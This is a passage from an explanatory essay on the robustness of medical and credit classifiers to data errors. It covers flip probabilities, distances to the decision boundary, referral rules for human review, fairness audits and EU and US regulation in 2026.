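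Repeating the measurement on real patients avoids these problems. Campagner and colleagues cite a 1997 report by Spodick and Bishop, in which a computer's interpretations of two electrocardiograms recorded one minute apart differed grossly in four of ten cases. That software is long outdated, but the same design can be used to measure a flip rate without assuming anything about the noise.

### Steady averages, changing patients

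A model's overall performance can stay nearly the same while its classifications of individual patients change. *Development of a blood-based extracellular vesicle classifier* describes a test for early pancreatic cancer based on seven biomarkers, measured in particles that cells release into the blood. Its developers created 100 altered versions of their test data, based on the variation they had observed in each biomarker.

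AUROC averaged 0.967 and ranged from 0.962 to 0.971. Sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, averaged 92.7% and ranged from 89.6% to 96.0%. At least 6.4% of the cancer patients must therefore have received different results from the versions with the lowest and highest sensitivity. The share could be as high as 14.4% if each version detected all the patients the other missed. The share of patients whose results differ is more relevant to a patient, and the developers could have reported it from the same simulations.

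### One feature at a time

*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating diagnostic models, proposes a simpler noise test. The tester adds increasing noise to one feature, leaves the others unchanged and recalculates the model's performance at each step, then does the same for the next feature. The robustness threshold is the largest amount of noise at which the loss in performance stays acceptable, such as a drop of less than 5% in the F1 score, which combines the share of positive results that are correct with the share of sick patients detected. The paper gives no results for the test.

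The test helps identify which measurement needs the most care, but it misses flips that require errors in more than one measurement. Suppose a ward's alarm sounds if at least two of three vital signs are above their limits, and each of a patient's three is below its limit by one standard deviation of its measurement error. Noise in a single vital sign cannot set off the alarm. With independent noise in all three, the alarm sounds 6.8% of the time. If one cause moves all three together, it sounds 15.9% of the time.

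Blood test results often share causes. Dehydration, for example, raises several concentrations at once. *Framework for Testing Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Classifiers* notes that correlations between biomarkers also increase as laboratories measure more of them. Changing one biomarker while holding closely related ones fixed may therefore produce a combination of values that no patient could have, as with the loan instalment that changed when the loan did not.

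Like AUROC, the F1 score can also stay the same while individual patients change sides.

### A breast cancer patient near a treatment cut-off

Errors in clinical records also affect categorical entries. *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* cites published discordance rates (the share of cases in which two assessments disagree) of 5% to 15% for several standard entries about a tumour, including its type and the status of the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and the growth-related protein HER2.

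The test's developers took 10% as a typical rate and made 100 altered copies of their data. Tumour stages moved up or down by one category with a probability of 10%, which is a sensible model of a borderline judgement. The changes to tumour type are less realistic because the developers flipped the entries for "ductal" and "lobular" independently. A tumour recorded only as ductal therefore becomes both in 9% of copies, neither in another 9%, and purely lobular, the most obvious mistake, in only 1%.

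A hypothetical example shows how to convert a discordance rate into a flip probability. A model predicts that a patient has an 8% risk of recurrence, and her hospital offers chemotherapy at 10% or above. In log-odds, her score is −2.44 and the cut-off is −2.20, so her score margin is −0.245. Her record lists the tumour as ER-positive, PR-positive and HER2-negative. A negative ER result would add 0.6 to her score, and a negative PR result and a positive HER2 result would each add 0.15.

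A different ER result would flip the decision by itself. Neither of the other two would, but together they add 0.30, which is enough. If each result changes on retesting with probability d, independently of the others, the flip probability is

d + (1 − d)d².

The first term covers a changed ER result, and the second covers an unchanged ER result with changes in both of the others.

| Discordance rate | Chance that retesting flips the decision | Error rate of a single test | Chance that the correct entries would flip it |
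|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 15% | 16.9% | 8.2% | 8.8% |

The last two columns are instead about whether her present record is wrong. When two tests disagree, only one is wrong. If both have the same error rate e and err independently, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a discordance of 10% implies an error rate of about 5.3%. These figures assume that positive and negative results are equally reliable. If most tumours are ER-positive, a positive ER result is more reliable than the table shows and a negative one is less reliable.

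Correlated errors could also change the result. At a discordance of 10%, the chance that retesting flips her decision is at least 10%, because a change in ER alone is enough. The chance could reach 20% if PR and HER2 always changed together but never along with ER. Her distance to the boundary, counted in entries, is 1 in every case, so it does not reflect these probabilities, but it does identify the entry to check. If a second test confirms her ER status and errors in the other two entries are independent, the chance of a flip is only 1%.

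### When another hospital measures differently

Random errors move some patients above a cut-off and others below it, whereas a systematic difference, such as a blood pressure cuff that always reads high, shifts everyone's predicted risk in the same direction. For women of 65 like the one in the statin example, a cuff that reads 5 mmHg too high adds 0.064 to the log-odds. That would move women whose correct risk is between 4.7% and 5% above the 5% cut-off, and would move no one below it.

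Studies in real hospitals rarely isolate this effect. In *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters*, Safdari, Keshav and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees to detect COVID-19 from four blood counts at a hospital in Italy. The model's AUROC was 0.84 on Italian patients, but 0.69 on patients in Brazil and 0.65 on those from Western European hospitals. The share of uninfected people it classified correctly fell from 73% in Italy to 45% in Brazil. An earlier Italian model they cite detected 85% to 91% of infections in other Italian datasets, but 29% to 37% in three Brazilian ones.

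Different blood analysers could have contributed, but only the Italian hospital's analyser is known, not those used for the Brazilian data. Safdari and colleagues standardised the blood counts. Standardising each hospital's counts separately removes any constant difference between analysers, but also real differences between groups of patients.

Their data also point to another cause. Monocytes, a type of white blood cell and one of the model's four inputs, were higher in infected patients in the Brazilian test data but lower in infected patients in the Italian data. Because of this reversal, the monocyte count would have pushed the model towards wrong predictions even if it had been measured perfectly. To measure the effect of the analyser alone, researchers would have to run the same patients' blood through both analysers and count how many of the model's decisions changed.

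### Distances for individual patients

None of these clinical studies measures how far individual patients are from the decision boundary. Campagner and colleagues come closest, observing that the two models that lost the least performance, the support vector machine and boosted trees, are both designed to keep training cases away from the boundary. They propose that a large margin is necessary but not sufficient for robustness to natural variation, though they don't test this explanation.

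For logistic regression, one of the seven models, the formula for linear scores would have given each patient's exact flip probability with almost no extra work. It uses the patient's score margin and the estimated variation of her blood values. Comparing these probabilities with results from repeat blood tests would have shown whether the noise model was realistic.

Researchers have computed distances for tabular medical data mainly on small public datasets, as in CERTIFAI's comparison of diabetes models and Scholten's attacks on TabPFN with breast cancer data. They measured those distances in standard deviations across patients or similar units. None of this work both expresses each patient's distance for a clinical model in units of known measurement error and checks it against what happens when the same patient is measured again.

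## How can an institution use these measures?

A lender or hospital can compare its own model's distances to the decision boundary with the actual errors in its data, because it holds the records and can measure some of the recorded values again. It can then send fragile decisions, which an error of realistic size could change, to a human reviewer and check whether some groups of people receive more of these decisions than others. The law leaves the choice of measure to the institution.

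### A fragility test, step by step

1. Name the change that might flip decisions. Accidental errors call for a flip probability, and deliberate misreporting calls for a distance. If the concern is a refit, the lender should train several models and compare their decisions.
2. Choose the units and the permitted changes. To learn how large accidental errors are, a lender can compare a few hundred applications with the original documents. For misreporting, it should list the entries an applicant could falsify and recalculate any that depend on them, such as the instalment.
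3. Choose a measure that the model type allows, using the table below.
4. Compute the measure for every case and keep all the values, not only their average.
5. Check a sample of cases with a second method. If a search finds a flip at a smaller distance than a verifier's lower bound, one of the programs has a bug. If changes that fool another model also flip this one at smaller distances than the search found, the search is too weak.
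6. Set a referral rule, which determines the cases that go to a human, on data that played no part in training the model.
7. Monitor the results, and repeat the test after every refit.

| Model | Boundary distance | Flip probability | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | exact formula | exact formula for normal errors | random sampling |
| Points score | integer program | sum over combinations of wrong entries | listing every possible row |
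| Single tree | nearest leaf with the other decision | sum over leaves | random sampling |
| Forest or boosted trees | integer program, or clique bound for large models | random sampling | attack that moves between leaves |
| Neural network | search for the nearest flip point | random sampling | flips found on another model |

### Which cases should a human review?

Scher and Trügler suggest that an insurer could have a person reassess its less robust decisions to avoid liability problems. Their experiments don't include human reviewers, so they don't show how well this works. Such a rule differs from one that selects decisions by predicted probability.

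Suppose a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 has approved 1,000 applicants, and its predicted probabilities are right. Employers confirm salaried applicants' data, so errors shift their log-odds with a standard deviation of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the self-employed. The lender could refer every approval with a repayment probability below 0.6, or every approval with a flip probability of at least 5%.

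| Approved applicants | Number | Repayment probability | Flip probability | Probability rule | Flip rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 40 | 0.52 | 21% | refer | refer |
| Salaried | 60 | 0.57 | 0.2% | refer | – |
| Salaried | 700 | 0.80 | 0.0% | – | – |
| Self-employed | 25 | 0.57 | 29% | refer | refer |
| Self-employed | 45 | 0.67 | 7.8% | – | refer |
| Self-employed | 130 | 0.80 | 0.3% | – | – |

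One random draw of the errors would flip about 20 of the 1,000 approvals. The probability rule refers 125 cases, including about 16 of those flips, and the flip rule refers 110, including about 19.

The probability rule misses the 45 self-employed applicants at 0.67, whose approvals depend on unconfirmed figures. A reviewer should check their documents. The flip rule misses the 60 salaried applicants at 0.57, 43% of whom will default. Errors in their data would almost never change the decision, so only new information about their ability to repay would help the reviewer. Neither rule refers the 830 applicants at 0.80, although 166 of them will default, about 70% of all the defaults the lender should expect.

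If each review takes half an hour, the flip rule requires 55 hours of review and using both rules requires 85. Raising the flip threshold to 10% would exclude the 45 self-employed applicants at 0.67 from review and save 22.5 hours, but would miss three or four more flips. The lender has to decide whether catching one flip justifies about 13 reviews.

To test a rule, the lender can check the documents behind past applications, correct the entries and run the model again to see which decisions flip. It needs many cases for this, because if it finds only 20 flips and the rule caught 16, the catch rate of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Once the rule is in use, the lender should also check a random sample of the cases it doesn't refer, or it won't find the flips that the rule misses.

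### Disclosure and gaming

Telling a refused applicant how far she is from approval can help her plan, but it can also help her lie on her next application. Under the original loan model, f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the nearest approval for an applicant at (−1, −1) is at (0, 0), which means €10,000 more income and four more years in her job. With a linear score and Euclidean distance, the line from an applicant to the nearest boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary, so anyone who knows the scaling can reconstruct the lender's whole boundary from this one explanation and work out the smallest lie that would get any other refused applicant approved. A neural network's boundary usually curves, so one explanation reveals only the part nearby.

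Keeping the referral rule secret makes cheating harder. A self-employed applicant with a score margin of −0.2 can get approved by overstating her income by €2,000. But the flip rule in the example refers self-employed applicants with margins below 0.82, so she would have to overstate it by about €10,200 to avoid a review. If the lender publishes its threshold, she knows how much to add. A sudden fall in the share of referrals may mean that applicants have learned the rule.

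A lender can limit the damage by suggesting only changes that it verifies or that make repayment more likely, such as paying off a debt. It can give exact distances to auditors but not to applicants.

### Auditing one decision

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, use flip points to write a report on a single decision. They search for the nearest flip point by letting every feature change, then one feature at a time, then chosen groups of features. The report shows the person which changes would make no difference and which would flip the decision.

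One of their networks rates people in a FICO credit dataset of 10,459 as good or bad risks, with 72.9% accuracy on test cases. For one person rated a bad risk, changing any one of the 20 features alone could not flip the decision, but changing both features in 29 of the 190 pairs could. The nearest flip point differed from this person's data in five features, including the time since the last late payment, which fell from two months to zero. A more recent late payment should make someone look riskier, so the network may have learned something wrong.

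Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found a fault in a network that predicts credit-card defaults with 81.8% accuracy. The network predicted that a 24-year-old woman with a bill of $3,913 would default. It made the same prediction when they reduced her bill to zero, although someone who owes nothing can't default. With her other data unchanged, the prediction flipped only when the bill reached −$2,310,000. They explain that the training data contained no examples that would have taught the network that people with no debt can't default. The test accuracy had not revealed the problem.

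### Auditing a group

To audit a group, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compute each person's nearest flip point and subtract that person's data from it. The differences show which features usually have to change, and in which direction. They also propose copying each record with only the person's gender changed, then comparing the decisions and distances within each pair.

The first part of this audit was applied to a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people born in Mexico, the nearest flip point had a different gender for 40% of the women but less than 1% of the men. Being male therefore moves the network's prediction towards a high income. The figures don't show how often changing gender alone would flip a decision, because other features changed too.

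A distance can also reveal an effect that is easy to miss in a probability. The network gave a 25-year-old Black man with an 11th-grade education a 0.9989 probability of a low income, and changing his race moved this by at most 0.0007. But when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary kept his education fixed, his nearest flip point had an age of 41.9 if he was Black and 32.4 if he was Asian, with almost no difference in the other features. A fall from 0.9989 to 0.9982 is a change of 0.5 in log-odds, however, so comparing log-odds might have revealed the effect with less computation. The age gap nearly vanished when education could also change (30.3 against 29.9), so an auditor should report which features could change.

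Redundant features can distort an audit. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained the FICO network on all 23 original features, the three that most influenced flips were the three that nearly duplicated information in the others. Removing them raised test accuracy from 70.8% to 72.9%, though some of that gain could be chance because the test set had only about 2,100 cases.

Flip points can also help repair a model. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary created an age bias in the credit-card model by removing 70% of the people under 35 from the training data. Age went from the least influential feature to the third most influential, and being young counted against a customer. They looked for defaulters whose nearest flip point was older and non-defaulters whose nearest flip point was younger. They added these flip points to the training data, labeled with each person's original outcome, which pushes the boundary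 away in the direction of age. After retraining, age ranked 11th in influence and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 80.9%. However, they don't report error rates for younger and older customers, so it is unclear how much fairer the decisions became.

### Training for equal distances

Instead of repairing a finished model, *FaiR-N* builds the comparison between groups into training. Its motivating example is a woman who would need $10,000 more income to get a loan when a similar man would need only $5,000. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

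prediction error + λ_F × (gap between the groups' average distances) + λ_R / (average distance of everyone)

λ_F and λ_R set the weights of fairness and robustness. In the fairness term, people who receive the favourable decision count as zero, because they don't need to change anything. All distances here are log-odds gaps, not distances between inputs.

The table compares ordinary networks with *FaiR-N* networks, using averages over five training runs. The gap in average distance is calculated from the paper's fairness index. The last column compares how often the model correctly classifies members of each group who belong to the favourable class.

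| Data and groups | Accuracy | Gap in average distance | Gap in recognition, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, men and women | 82.1% → 80.8% | 0.69 → 0.03 | 39.9 → 5.0 |
| German credit, over 25 and up to 25 | 76.7% → 75.0% | 0.06 → 0.06 | 12.0 → 5.3 |
| Medical visits, white and non-white | 84.8% → 83.8% | 0.32 → 0.05 | 10.4 → 3.5 |

The method lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points. On the census data, it nearly closed a large gap in distance. On German credit, the distances were almost equal to begin with, so there was little gap to close, although the method reduced the difference in recognition.

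A separate check with CERTIFAI's genetic search, which measures distances between inputs, supports the census result. The gap between men and women fell from 0.68 to 0.06. The claim that the networks also became more robust is weaker. Their average log-odds gap rose on all three datasets, but this can happen when a network becomes more confident, even if its boundary doesn't move.

Fairness and robustness can also conflict. Fairness training moves refused members of the disadvantaged group closer to the boundary, while robustness training moves everyone away from it. Weighting fairness too heavily makes the network give everyone the favourable decision, which closes the gap between groups because all distances then count as zero.

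### Is equal distance fair?

The fairness term in *FaiR-N* combines how many people a lender refuses with how far they are from approval. If the lender refuses 20% of men at an average distance of 2 and 40% of women at an average distance of 1, the product is 0.4 for both groups, so the term is zero even though the lender refuses women twice as often.

Equal distances also don't give equal protection when one group's data contain larger errors. Suppose a salaried and a self-employed applicant are both approved with a score margin of 0.5, and their scores have normally distributed errors with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5, respectively. The chance that an error reverses the approval is 2.3% for the salaried applicant and 15.9% for the self-employed one. The self-employed applicant would need twice the margin to have the same risk.

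For refused applicants, a larger distance makes data errors less likely to flip the refusal, but it also means more work to get approved. Doubling the distance for refused self-employed applicants would give them the same flip probability as salaried applicants, but it would also double the effort the lender demands of them. As long as the two groups' data errors differ, no single distance can equalise both flip probability and effort. Better records for the self-employed would make their data more reliable, which moving the boundary would not do.

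Equalising distances can also spoil calibration. If the lender adds 0.5 to the log-odds of one group whose probabilities were right, it will predict 0.62 for members who repay half the time. Equal average distance is therefore a poor target on its own. An auditor can learn more by comparing distances, flip probabilities and calibration between groups, separately for approvals and refusals. In medicine, the effort interpretation may not apply, because the favourable class can be one that patients should not try to join. In the medical data above, it is people with at least ten visits, who are likely to be more ill.

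### What the rules require in late 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their use, but it doesn't name a robustness metric. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page says that providers must declare accuracy metrics in the instructions, that systems should withstand errors and faults, and that security measures should cover adversarial examples. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, which reproduces the law with its new dates.

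*Essential Services Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk but fraud detection does not. A medical system can be high-risk if, for example, it decides who is eligible for public healthcare. The European Commission gives the example of a system that checks whether people are eligible for a mammogram and then invites them. A medical system can also be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale.

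None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and healthcare eligibility, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, mainly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so a lender that refits an old model must judge whether the refit is a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

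The robustness duties may shrink further for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act. In those areas, parts of the Act, possibly including Article 15, need not apply. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise medical-device law and the AI Act's list of product laws.

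The 2026 regulation makes some group audits easier. It lets providers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes testing a model on new cases and later periods, validating it (usually before first use) and monitoring it as customers and markets change, but it does not name a robustness metric. Its standards are not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC's *Model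 Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models and announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI.
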